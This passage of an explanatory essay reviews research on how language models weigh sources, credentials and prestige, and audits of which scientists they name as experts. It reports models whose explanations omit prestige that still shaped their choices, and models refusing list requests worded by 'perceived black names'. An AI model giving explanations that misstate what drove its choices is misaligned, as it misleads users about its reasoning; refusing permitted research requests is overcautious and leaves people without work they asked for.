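To test the system, the researchers built nine artificial sources, each with documents on about 60% of the questions. Reliable sources gave true information 90% of the time and adversarial ones 10%. The system scored the sources on 200 questions, and the researchers tested the answers to 1,400. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a small model, Llama 3 8B, on one of three sets of general-knowledge questions.

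| Adversarial sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Unweighted vote | RA-RAG | Weighted by true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did about as well as a system given the sources' true reliabilities. In a test with 1,000 sources and a different model, stopping after four answers cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

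Hwang and colleagues then tried the scoring method on two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and searched Google News for evidence. The method estimated that 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0% of the three sources' claims were true, compared with 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% according to human checks. The estimates are close, but the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already ruled on the politicians' claims, so the searches may simply have found reports of its verdicts.

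### When most sources share a mistake

RA-RAG coped with seven adversarial sources out of nine because their false answers rarely matched. The researchers generated nine wrong answers to each question, and a source that gave false information picked one of them at random. Two reliable sources could therefore often outvote the adversarial ones. If all seven had given the same false answers, those answers would have won most of the first votes, and the adversarial sources would have received the best scores.

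A small example shows why later rounds don't correct this. Suppose five sources answer ten yes-or-no questions. A and B get all ten right. C, D and E learned the subject from the same faulty textbook and get the same four wrong. In the first vote, C, D and E win those four questions by three to two. Marked against the winning answers, they score ten out of ten, while A and B score six. C, D and E then have more weight in the second vote, so they win again, and the scores stop changing with the less accurate sources rated above the accurate ones.

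If someone had run this method on American geology journals in 1950, it would also have marked down supporters of continental drift. Without outside answers to check against, these scores measure agreement with other sources, so the method is closer to deferring to consensus than to checking a record.

A few outside answers can make a large difference. If someone independently checked just two of the four disputed questions, A and B would prove more accurate on them. When Dong and colleagues set the starting accuracies using Freebase, a public database of facts, the average squared error of their main model fell from 0.105 to 0.054. But Freebase also supplied many of the answers used to mark the test, so some of the improvement may be circular.

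### Short records and claims that never resolve

A weather forecaster finds out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, but toxicologists may wait decades, and even then their claims may be checked only against another panel's judgement, as with diesel exhaust. A record in such a field will consist mostly of claims that were easy to check, which may not be those that take the most expertise. Researchers who take on the hardest questions may also have worse records than colleagues who avoid them.

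Short records are often misleading too. Suppose 100 sources are right 60% of the time and five are right 90% of the time. After ten claims each, about five of the weak sources and four of the strong ones would get at least nine right. A source with this record is therefore slightly more likely to be weak than strong. After 50 claims, a weak source would almost never be right 90% of the time by luck.

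In *Track Records*, Huang used a simulation to show that trusting early records can do lasting harm. Simulated scientists tried to work out how often a coin lands heads. Each tossed the coin once per round and could see how well everyone had predicted the tosses so far. In one version they relied only on their own tosses, while in the other they also moved their opinions towards those of the scientists with the best records. Over 600 runs of 100 rounds, the scientists who listened to the best performers ended up, on average, with less accurate beliefs than those who worked alone.

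This happened because some scientists had good records by luck after a few tosses, and their opinions spread. Once everyone believed much the same thing, nobody could tell from the records who was better. When the scientists waited until the 51st round before trusting anyone, listening to others made them much more accurate. The scientists in the model share only conclusions, and sharing data would probably reduce the problem. But assistants could make it worse if they all recommended the same few early winners to the researchers who produce the next round of evidence.

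A good record also doesn't guarantee that a source will stay reliable. Hwang and colleagues warn that a reliable source may suddenly publish a lot of false information, for instance after someone hacks its account. An assistant could not have predicted from the CDC's long record on vaccines that the agency was about to rewrite its page on autism.

It is also unclear how far success in one subject carries over to another. In Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), Scott Alexander half-jokingly suggests taking investment advice from economists who believed that people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture when this was still a fringe view. This should work to some extent if there is a general ability to sort through competing claims. Tetlock's superforecasters seem to have such an ability, since they answered questions about many countries and topics. But Linus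 Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went on to promote large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, and controlled trials found no benefit. An assistant should probably keep a separate record for each subject and give a little weight to success elsewhere when that record is short.

### Using AI to compile track records

Few people have had time to check everything a public figure has said, but AI can now do much of this work. *Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a browser tool for "reliability tracking". The tool would collect a person's past public statements, take a dated sample and sort it into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then check the facts against primary sources, the predictions against later events and the promises against what the person did. Users would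 see a rating for each type, possibly with a note that someone is reliable on one topic but overpromises on another.

Forethought considers this more or less feasible already and says early prototypes exist. It estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and several hundred dollars, depending on how many claims the tool checked and how thoroughly. It also suggests tracking which features of a study, including who did it, predict whether other researchers can replicate the result. This may be the most promising use in science, because a replication can test a claim within a few years even if the larger question stays open.

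Forethought also discusses problems with the idea. Many public statements are too vague to rate, so it suggests averaging over plausible interpretations. People could protect their ratings by saying only obvious things or by deleting old mistakes, so the tool would have to track both. People with poor ratings might sue. On disputed subjects, Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources count as the truth, or labelling the claim as controversial. Neither option would help much with a dispute like the one over aspartame. A user who trusts IARC and one who trusts the FDA would get different ratings for the same toxicologist, and both would still have to decide whom to trust.

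A post on the forum LessWrong, *tracking expert influential predictions about ai*, proposes a similar record of what influential people have predicted about AI. It warns that people might start changing their views based on one another's reputations instead of thinking about the question, which is close to what happened in Huang's simulation. It also notes that someone could build up a good record, use it to shift opinion and then make a bad prediction. Dishonest sources would have more reason to do this if millions of people relied on assistants that ranked sources by record. An assistant could reduce this incentive by trusting a good record less when the source has an unusually large stake in the new claim.

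## Do models give credentials the weight they deserve?

A model that changes its answer because a doctor disagrees isn't necessarily biased. Suppose a model is answering a medical exam question with four options, and assigns a 55% chance to option A and 15% to each of the others. It is then told that a physician who gets 90% of such questions right chose B. If the physician's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, B is now 83% likely to be right. The model should switch to B, even if A later turns out to be right. If it had started out 99% sure of A, it should still be 91% sure after seeing the physician's answer.

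Whether deference is reasonable depends on how reliable the source is and how much the model already knows. Most experiments measure neither. They change the label on a claim and report a flip rate, which is the share of a model's choices that change when only the authority signals do. A high flip rate shows that a model is sensitive to credentials, but not that it is too sensitive. The evidence of bias is stronger if a credential sways the model without adding information, outweighs better evidence that the model can see, or counts for just as much after the model has learned the facts the credential stood in for.

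### When the source is all the model has

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how much a source affects a model's answer when the model has no other evidence. They gave 13 downloadable models two small tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and asked which value was correct. The people, places and products were fictional, so the models couldn't have learned the answer in training. The sources, also fictional, included government agencies (the "Civil Registry" of an invented town), newspapers, named individuals, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505.

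The researchers measured how far the sources changed a model's choice between table A and table B:

preference for A's source = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources shown)

If a model gives A a 50% chance when no sources are shown, and 62% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media account, it prefers the agency by 12 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any tendency to favour A for other reasons. The researchers showed each of 7,440 pairs in both orders and averaged the results.

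All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the models preferred both government and newspapers to both individuals and social media accounts. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but an academic title before a person's name made only a small difference.

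Most of these preferences look sensible. A civil registry keeps the official record of births, while anyone can open a social media account, and the models had no other way to choose. Follower counts are weaker evidence because they measure fame. But neither table was true, so the experiment can't show whether the preferences were too strong.

It does show a clear mistake with repetition. When the researchers showed the social media account's table twice and the government's once, every model preferred the social media version. Repeating the table shifted preferences by 30 points on average when the account name was the same, and by 34 when it was different. When a single copy appeared under both account names, preferences shifted by only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's version. The models were therefore responding mainly to how often the text appeared, even though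 only a second account adds any evidence. Naphade's models made a similar mistake with paraphrased documents.

Telling the models to consider the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with a training method, which they tried on one small model. In another version, the models could also choose "Can't be answered". This was the right response when the prompt named no sources, yet eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%.

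### Advice from physicians, experts and friends

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine that the models had some chance of answering themselves. After each question, the researchers added one line in which someone endorsed an answer without giving reasons. The endorser had one of four ranks, which in medicine ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The table shows how these endorsements changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without any endorsement, the model got 54.3% right.

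| Endorser | Change when the endorser was right (points) | Change when the endorser was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The mistaken physician also made the model more confident. Its entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the options, fell by 0.26.

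Physicians who were right raised the model's accuracy by slightly more than the 36 points it lost when they were wrong. If real physicians got 90% of these questions right and the effects in the table carried over, listening to them would raise the model's accuracy from 54% to about 85%. Listening to any physician who was right at least about half the time would help. The real gain would probably be smaller, because physicians make most of their mistakes on hard questions, where the model is also likely to need help. The rise in confidence is not in itself a sign of bias. The model in the opening example also became more confident, going from 55% sure of A to 83% sure of B.

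The first row is harder to defend, because the model's accuracy fell by 13 points when a first-year student endorsed the right answer. That would make sense only if first-year students did worse than chance. Gemma 3 12B similarly lost 9 points when the first-year student was right and gained 1 when the student was wrong. These models seem to have treated a low rank as a reason to avoid an answer, which is also a misuse of credentials.

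The method limits what the other results can show. Mammen and colleagues read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the option letters, so the models never wrote out any reasoning. Some unaided scores were close to guessing, such as Phi-4's 18% on mathematics questions with five options. Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as easy to sway as others, but they tested those models without letting them reason before answering.

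The researchers also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. For about 30 questions in each field, they wrote correct answers in the style of an expert and of a beginner, without mentioning anyone's rank. They ran both versions through a model and used the average difference in activations as a "steering vector". When they subtracted this vector from the activations of models that had been shown a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer, accuracy on a second set of medical questions moved back towards its level without an endorsement. Adding the vector made models defer more to low-ranking endorsers. A model's response to the word "physician" therefore seems to overlap with its response to expert-sounding prose. But the researchers published the main result only for wrong endorsements, as a chart without exact numbers, so it doesn't show whether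 the subtraction also made models ignore physicians who were right, which would remove useful deference.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar intervention and checks for some side effects. In seven of eight models, one note from a "verified source" endorsing a wrong answer overturned 45% to 88% of the answers the model had previously got right. Removing an "authority direction" from the activations cut agreement with wrong sources by tens of percentage points in four of five model families, with no detectable loss on a general knowledge test or a mathematics test. Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user also proved to be partly separate habits, since an intervention could weaken one without affecting the other equally. Developers who train a model not to flatter its users therefore can't assume that it will also resist a wrong source. But "verified" implies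 that somebody has checked the claim, and a model that can't check the claim itself has some reason to believe this. Citations can also mislead models. They lowered factual accuracy in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), whose benchmark shares the name AuthorityBench with the one that rates websites.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested how models respond to the same opinion from different sources. They asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had given a particular answer. That answer was right half the time, regardless of who gave it. The table shows how often the models followed a wrong answer given by a group of nine.

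| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. Only the researchers knew that the opinions carried no information about the answer. Anyone who hears that nine experts agree would normally expect them to be right more than half the time.

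For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could also read the probabilities behind its answers to the reading questions. Nine experts giving the same wrong answer shifted the log-odds towards it by 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. The formula for weighting sources by their record, log(p/(1 − p)), converts these shifts into implied accuracies. The prompt didn't say how the experts had reached their answers. If the model treated the nine opinions as independent, it acted as if each expert were right 71% of the time, each language model 60% and each friend 56%. These estimates are modest, and the one for experts is rather low. But if all nine experts had copied one original, the same shift would be reasonable only if that original were right more than 99.9% of the time.

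The reading questions also came with a passage to check. An expert's opinion should add little once a model has read the passage, so following the experts on more than a third of these questions looks like too much deference. This argument is weaker for the moral questions, where the models had less basis for their own answers. Their unaided accuracy was 62% to 87% on the moral questions and 88% to 90% on the reading questions.

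In a second experiment, the models were shown opposite answers from one human and one language model. They rarely changed their own answers, so a single expert had much less effect than nine who agreed. On the reading questions, they changed 7% of their answers when the human was an expert, and 91% of those changes were towards the expert. When the human was a friend, they changed 4%, and 60% of those changes were towards the language model.

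### Choosing between papers

An assistant that recommends reading may have to choose among several papers that suit the question. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to pick one paper out of ten for each of 250 computer science questions. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue (the journal or conference that published it) and citation count, along with its authors' h-indices and affiliations. The researchers then swapped the authority signals between high-ranking and low-ranking papers, left the titles and abstracts unchanged, and asked again. The models changed 39% of their choices. GPT-5.4 changed the fewest, at 22%, and Llama 3.1 8B the most, at 63%.

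To see which signals mattered, the researchers ran a pilot in which all ten papers had the same title and abstract. Venue had 35% of the total weight, the authors' median h-index 29%, their highest h-index 19%, citations 14% and affiliation 3%. These weights come from three small models, and the five signals together explained only a little of their choices.

Some of the 39% is probably noise. The models ran with their usual randomness, and the researchers didn't repeat any question with the signals unchanged, so nobody knows how many choices would have changed anyway. High-ranking papers made up 30% of the candidates. They received 52% of the recommendations before the swap and 32.5% after it, a drop too large to be noise alone.

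Prestige only partly explained the models' choices, though. The low-ranking papers given the impressive details gained less than half of the recommendations that the high-ranking ones lost, and only 41% of the changed choices went to a paper with a higher authority score. In another version, the researchers inflated only the signals of middle-ranking papers. This changed 22% of choices, and 68% of those went to a paper with a higher score. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the inflated papers slightly less often than expected by chance.

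Jinadu and colleagues count any such change as bias, because the user asked for the paper that best addressed the question and the model didn't disclose that it was using prestige. They wouldn't count it if the user had asked for highly cited work. By this standard, a model can be biased even if it gives prestige no more weight than it deserves. A conference's reviewers see the whole paper, while the model sees only an abstract, so a good venue is some evidence that the methods are sound. It is much weaker evidence that the paper is about the user's question, and the abstract usually shows whether it is.

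A swap may also do the user little harm, since both papers may answer the question equally well. The study has no relevance ratings, so it can't show whether the swaps led to worse recommendations. The harm may be greater for researchers whose papers are passed over. If an assistant breaks thousands of ties in favour of well-known venues, equally good work published elsewhere will find fewer readers.

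*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of articles with the same content, attributed to different real publishers. In the research tests, the models chose which paper to recommend for a seminar. They chose the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. A sensible reader would treat a medical journal the same way. There were exceptions. For papers on computational linguistics, for example, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist machine translation conference.

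Khan and colleagues also found inconsistencies that are hard to excuse. Models responded differently to a news outlet's age when the prompt gave its founding date rather than the number of years, although the two are equivalent. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its X handle. Khan and colleagues don't argue that models should have no preferences among sources, since such preferences can help users find good ones.

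### What models say about prestige and what they do

A user who worries that prestige will sway an assistant might tell it to ignore prestige. Jinadu and colleagues tested two such instructions. In the mild one, they told models to judge technical contribution, method and relevance, and not to consider fame, institutions, h-indices or citation counts. In the strong one, they also ruled out venues and told models to judge only the abstract. The table compares how often the models' explanations mentioned prestige with how often their choices changed after a swap.

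| Instruction | Explanations that mentioned prestige | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction reduced mentions by 24 points but changed choices by only 13. Part of this gap comes from the wording, because both instructions also told the models to justify their choice by content alone, which a model could do without choosing differently. The count of mentions is also rough, since it included words like "impactful" and "recent". Still, an explanation that leaves out prestige is poor evidence that prestige didn't affect the choice. Venue, the strongest signal in the pilot, accounted for less than 3% of the mentions.

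The mild instruction seems to have backfired on the three most capable models. The share of changed choices rose from 21% to 26% for GPT-5.4, from 28% to 32% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these increases is statistically significant alone, though the three together are. This may be because the mild instruction didn't mention venues, so the models relied on them more. Neither instruction did much to reduce the effect of inflated signals. Even with the strong one, the share of changed choices fell only from 21.8% to 21.0%.

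Khan and colleagues found something similar with news. They gave models left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on each of 3,855 events and asked them to choose one. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

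Asking a model which sources it trusts is also an unreliable test. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their choices in 195 cases. In 139, the stated preference pointed the same way as the choices but was significantly stronger, and in 38 it was the opposite of the model's choices. Khan and colleagues found that how well stated preferences matched choices varied widely between models and types of source. A better test of how an assistant uses credentials is to swap the source labels and see how its choices change.

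### Telling bias from sensible deference

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, directly compared how much models' choices depended on the source and how much on the quality of what it offered. They had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and scientific papers, using 4,822 requests with specific requirements. Another model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements to work out which websites each model preferred or avoided. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

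They then looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse result came from a website the model preferred and the better one from a website it avoided, the model chose the worse one 68% of the time. It chose the worse one 2% of the time when the websites were swapped, and 19% of the time when both websites were neutral. These figures are medians across models and types of search. This is better evidence of bias than a flip rate, because the rejected result met a requirement that the chosen one didn't.

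The website's name probably explains only part of this. When the researchers hid the names and then restored them, the preference scores changed by about 6 points in each direction. That is well below the typical scores for the most common websites, which were 15 points for preferred ones and 18 for avoided ones. Some of the preference may therefore come from how a website writes its titles and summaries, or from real quality that the list of requirements didn't cover. Swapping the names between matched results isolates the name's effect. In the searches for papers, a result was 9 to 21 points more likely to be chosen under a preferred name, depending on the model.

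Song and colleagues also tested whether a shop's name matters less once a model has the information it might otherwise infer from the name. Some shoppers had set a maximum price, but the product descriptions gave no prices, and models sometimes assumed that a preferred shop would be cheap. When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both products, Tulu 3 8B chose the preferred shop 59% of the time instead of 88%, so it had apparently been using the name mainly to infer the price. Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 96% to 94%. It may have been inferring something else, such as delivery or quality, but its preference looks more like bias. The researchers ran this test only for shopping. The equivalent for papers would be to give the model the full text, which Jinadu and colleagues think could reduce the effect of prestige.

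Another of their experiments suggests how a reasonable habit can become a bias. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, with an invented shop's name on the better one 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the request equally well. The shop's name had been a useful guide in training, but the models kept relying on it when the descriptions contained enough information to compare the products.

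It is hard to say how far these findings apply to the assistants people use now. Schuster and colleagues tested nothing larger than 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Mammen and colleagues nothing larger than 32 billion. The three leading models in the study by Jinadu and colleagues ran without extended reasoning, and newer ones have since replaced them. Those three changed their choices less than most of the small models did, which is encouraging, though small models may also be less consistent when nothing has changed. Khan and colleagues found stronger source preferences in larger models, and Song and colleagues found them in newer versions of Qwen and Llama, so larger or newer models won't necessarily solve the problem.

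Most of the experiments also required the model to choose a single letter, word or paper, whereas a real assistant can report that the physician and the textbook disagree, or ask what the physician's reasons were. None of the experiments told a model how often an expert had been right, although doing so would be the most direct way to test whether it gives credentials too much weight.

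## Whom do models name when asked for an expert?

People also ask assistants to name experts, for example when they need a supervisor, a conference speaker or someone to interview. The experiments in the last section gave models a set of sources to choose from. A model that answers without searching has no such set and can name only people it learned about in training.

Lisette Espín-Noboa, a computer scientist at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, needed keynote speakers for a workshop in 2021. According to Computer Weekly's *Can LLMs understand scientists?*, she tried Google Scholar, which ranks scientists by citations, and had to look through pages of men. She wondered whether language models would do better. She has since co-written three audits of the names that models give, all titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*.

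### Real physicists who don't fit the request

In the first audit, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six downloadable models to name physicists three times a day for a month. Some prompts were for the 5 or 100 most influential physicists, and others specified a field, a decade or a career stage. The researchers checked the names against the records of the American Physical Society (APS), which publishes many of the main physics journals, and against OpenAlex, a free database of research.

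Most of the names belonged to real physicists, but many didn't fit the request. Fewer than 75% of those named for a particular decade had been active in it, and even the best model matched the requested career stage only slightly more than half the time. The researchers also asked for a paper by each expert. For physics education research, Gemma 2 9B gave the same paper identifier for every name, and it didn't match any real paper.

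Physicists based in the US made up about 30% of the APS population but more than half of the recommendations in every task. All the models named too few people with Asian names, the largest group in the APS data, and too many with White names. They also favoured senior and productive researchers. About half of Gemma 2's recommendations were Nobel laureates.

Some of this follows from the prompts, which asked for "leading scientists". A list of the five most influential physicists probably should include Nobel laureates. The APS population includes everyone who has published in its journals, so the US share of leading physicists may well be higher than 30%.

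The requests for a scientist's "statistical twin", meaning someone with a similar academic profile, are better evidence of bias. When the scientist had a Spanish name, all the Llama models suggested people with Latino names, although a similar name is not evidence of expertise. Several models named a physicist when asked for one who was a twin of the politician Kamala Harris, and only Gemma 2 asked what "twin" meant.

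### Accuracy, diversity and parity

In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) repeated the physics tests with 22 models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their nine measures covered refusals, usable lists, duplicates, consistency and accuracy, as well as links between co-authors, similarity of careers, diversity and parity. The table shows average accuracy across the models, in percent.

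| Request | Names that matched a real physicist | Names that met the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter and materials physics | 90 | 59 |
| Physics education research | 82 | 48 |
| Active in the 1950s | 97 | 77 |
| Active in the 2000s | 89 | 77 |
| Early-career | 73 | 15 |
| Senior | 90 | 80 |

The models were therefore much worse at finding early-career physicists than senior ones. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers counted physicists as early-career only within ten years of starting to publish. But 15% is so low that the choice of cut-off is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

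Diversity measures how evenly a list is spread across groups, such as men and women. Parity measures how closely the list matches the make-up of the APS population. If p is a group's share of the list and q its share of the population, then:

diversity = −(the sum of p × log p over all groups) / log(number of groups)

parity = 1 − ½ × (the sum of |p − q| over all groups)

Suppose that 80% of physicists are men and 20% are women. Lists of ten names would then score as follows.

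| List | Diversity | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten men | 0 | 0.8 |
| Eight men and two women | 0.72 | 1 |
| Five men and five women | 1 | 0.7 |

The all-male list scores higher on parity than the evenly split one, so anyone who wants a fair list has to decide what "fair" means before choosing a measure.

The share of names that matched real physicists ranged from 63% for one version of Qwen3 to 93% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Gender diversity ranged from 0.44 to 0.69 and gender parity from 0.54 to 0.70. DeepSeek-V3.1 was near the top on both, at 0.67 and 0.69, so an accurate model doesn't have to give a narrow list. Parity by citations was much lower, between 0.31 and 0.44. This confirms that the models favour highly cited people, but full parity would be a strange goal because half of a list of leading physicists would have to come from the less cited half of all APS authors.

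Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested web search only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that search improves technical quality and reduces diversity and parity, but their detailed results are more mixed. Without search, about 90% of the names the two models gave matched real physicists, and search raised that share slightly or not at all. Search usually made the models less likely to return a usable list. Gender and ethnic diversity fell, while parity declined on some tasks but mostly held steady.

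The researchers suggest that search favours people who are prominent online, who tend to be senior or to work in developed countries. This would explain both effects, because a model can use web pages to confirm that a famous physicist exists, but searches also keep returning the same famous physicists. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. A clearer benefit of search was that Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often when asked for a physicist similar to a made-up person.

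### Who is asking, and from where

The third audit, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), covered 43 models and six disciplines, from biology to sociology. Each prompt gave the model the role of a PhD student looking for an adviser or a director looking to hire, in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa. The researchers asked in English, Spanish or German for one, five or ten junior or senior professors. They repeated each prompt ten times, sending 928,800 queries in total, and checked the names against records of 6.7 million scholars.

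The country named in the prompt affected who appeared, but the language and the role made almost no difference. The share of recommended scholars who worked in the named country was about 18 percentage points higher for Japan than for Germany, and 30 points lower for Ecuador than for Germany. The lists for Japan were the least varied in ethnicity and country, and their scholars had the most publications and citations. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues think these high counts may partly be an error, since databases often merge different people whose Asian names look the same in the Latin alphabet.

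A model could reasonably give a different list for each country, because the prompt put the country straight after the task and could be read as a request for an adviser in that country. On that reading, the low score for Ecuador is more worrying, because a student who wanted a local adviser would mostly have received names from elsewhere.

List length had a larger effect on accuracy. The share of names from the right field fell by about 30 points when the models gave five names instead of one, and by 42 when they gave ten. A user who asks for ten experts may therefore get a few good suggestions followed by several people from other fields.

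The choice of model strongly affected whether the list was usable, but had much less effect on who was on it. It accounted for only 2% to 7% of the explained variation in the main measures of diversity and parity. Newer models probably invent fewer names, especially if they search, but this result suggests they may still favour the same kinds of people.

### Why models remember famous researchers

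*Remembering Unequally* (Kalhor and Mashhadi, 2025) offers an explanation for models' preference for famous names. A researcher's name appears once at the top of each paper they write and again in the reference list of every paper that cites them. Highly cited names are therefore far more common in the scientific papers a model is trained on.

To test this, they asked three models to list the co-authors of 1,596 researchers from ten disciplines and eight regions. They scored each answer by how many of the researcher's real co-authors it included. With OpenAlex as the reference, DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.70 for highly cited researchers and 0.35 for less cited ones. Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.63 and 0.35, and Llama 4 Scout 0.49 and 0.32.

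These scores are too high, because Kalhor and Mashhadi compared only surnames and accepted fairly loose matches. Highly cited people also tend to have more co-authors, so a wrong guess is more likely to match one of them. But when they required nearly identical surnames, DeepSeek R1's scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10, so the relative gap grew. The gap also remained when they used the shorter co-author lists on Google Scholar.

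Larger studies of recognition have found similar results. Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, tested which of 100,000 physicists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models recognised. Recognition rose strongly with citations. The models significantly under-recognised women and researchers from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and the study identifies Wikipedia as one possible source of these gaps. A model is unlikely to list a physicist it can't recognise, because recognising a name is easier than recommending it.

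Models seem to favour well-known papers too. Algaba and colleagues had models generate reference lists for recent articles and reported "a heightened citation bias" compared with human authors. *Citing Less Critically* later found the same preference when models chose supporting citations.

### A study that found little bias

Tian, Liu and colleagues reported a different result in *Who Gets Recommended?* (January 2025). They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI. The recommended scholars did not differ significantly from the "real" important scholars by gender, race or country. They also rejected the hypothesis that models favour highly cited papers.

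The difference lies mainly in the comparison group. The audits compared models' lists with everyone who had published in a field, while Tian and colleagues compared them with 50 leading papers and 50 leading scholars, chosen by citations and then by hand. If 30% of a field's researchers work in the US, but 60% of its 50 most cited do, and 58% of the people on a model's list do, the list looks heavily biased by the first comparison and almost perfect by the second. Both results can be correct if models reproduce a field's existing hierarchy.

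The recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the benchmark papers, which Tian and colleagues had picked partly for being highly cited. Yet they also conclude that models prefer highly cited work. That conclusion is hard to judge because they counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false.

Another reason for caution is that each list had only 50 names, so even a difference between 60% and 75% would not be statistically significant. Only 20% of the papers recommended by Claude, the most accurate of the three models, counted as correct. The study is reasonable evidence that these models didn't add a large gender or country bias to the one already present among prominent AI researchers, but it doesn't show that they give less prominent researchers a fair chance.

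### A real researcher may be the wrong expert

All these studies check names against publication records, which are a weak test of expertise. In the second audit, an invented "Wei Zhang" would count as real if any APS author had that name, and a real physicist who publishes only in other journals would count as an error.

A more serious problem is that neither the three audits nor the other studies in this section tested requests for experts on a disputed question. The closest requests named a subfield, which can contain many people who have never worked on the question at issue.

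On aspartame, such a test would pass both Soffritti, whose group reported the positive animal results, and a JECFA toxicologist who found those results unconvincing, because both have published on the subject. A user given only one of these names would get a misleading impression of how far the specialists agree. The test might also reject a statistician who could judge the animal studies, because they work in a different field.

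Espín-Noboa and Méndez accept that checking whether the people named exist is only a baseline, and that publication data are a poor measure of relevance. They recommend expert judgement and reference lists checked by research communities. For a disputed question, the judges should probably include specialists from each side, who could say whether the people named had studied the question and whether the model left out anyone important.

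One of the audit's existing measures could also help. It measures how connected the people on a list are through joint papers, from 0 for no links to 1 when everyone belongs to one connected group. The average was 0.03 for the top five physicists and 0.28 for researchers similar to Réka Albert, a famous network scientist. The researchers don't consider high or low scores better in general. But for someone who wants several independent opinions, a high score is a concern because the experts may have reached their views together.

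### Should assistants widen the list?

One argument for naming less famous people is that ranking by citations brings the top names still more citations, as Daniele Barolo, the first audit's lead author, told Computer Weekly. An assistant that suggests the same few people to millions of users could speed this up. It would also keep overlooking able people users might prefer. For example, a student usually needs a supervisor who has time for them, which a Nobel laureate may not have.

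A narrow list can also give a misleading picture of the science. In 1950, a list of mostly American geologists would have hidden the disagreement over continental drift. Models' tendency to name researchers in the US could have the same effect today on any question where opinion varies by country.

One argument against steering the list is that it made the models less accurate. Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked models for lists of 100 physicists with various restrictions. Accuracy was lowest when they asked only for women, only for people with names perceived as Black, or only for people with few citations. It stayed high when they asked only for men. Asking for equal numbers from each gender or ethnic group increased variety, but a general request for a diverse list improved only gender diversity and lowered accuracy.

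The restrictions also led to more refusals, partly because of their wording. Some models objected that choosing people by "perceived black names" was racial profiling, and few real users would phrase a request that way.

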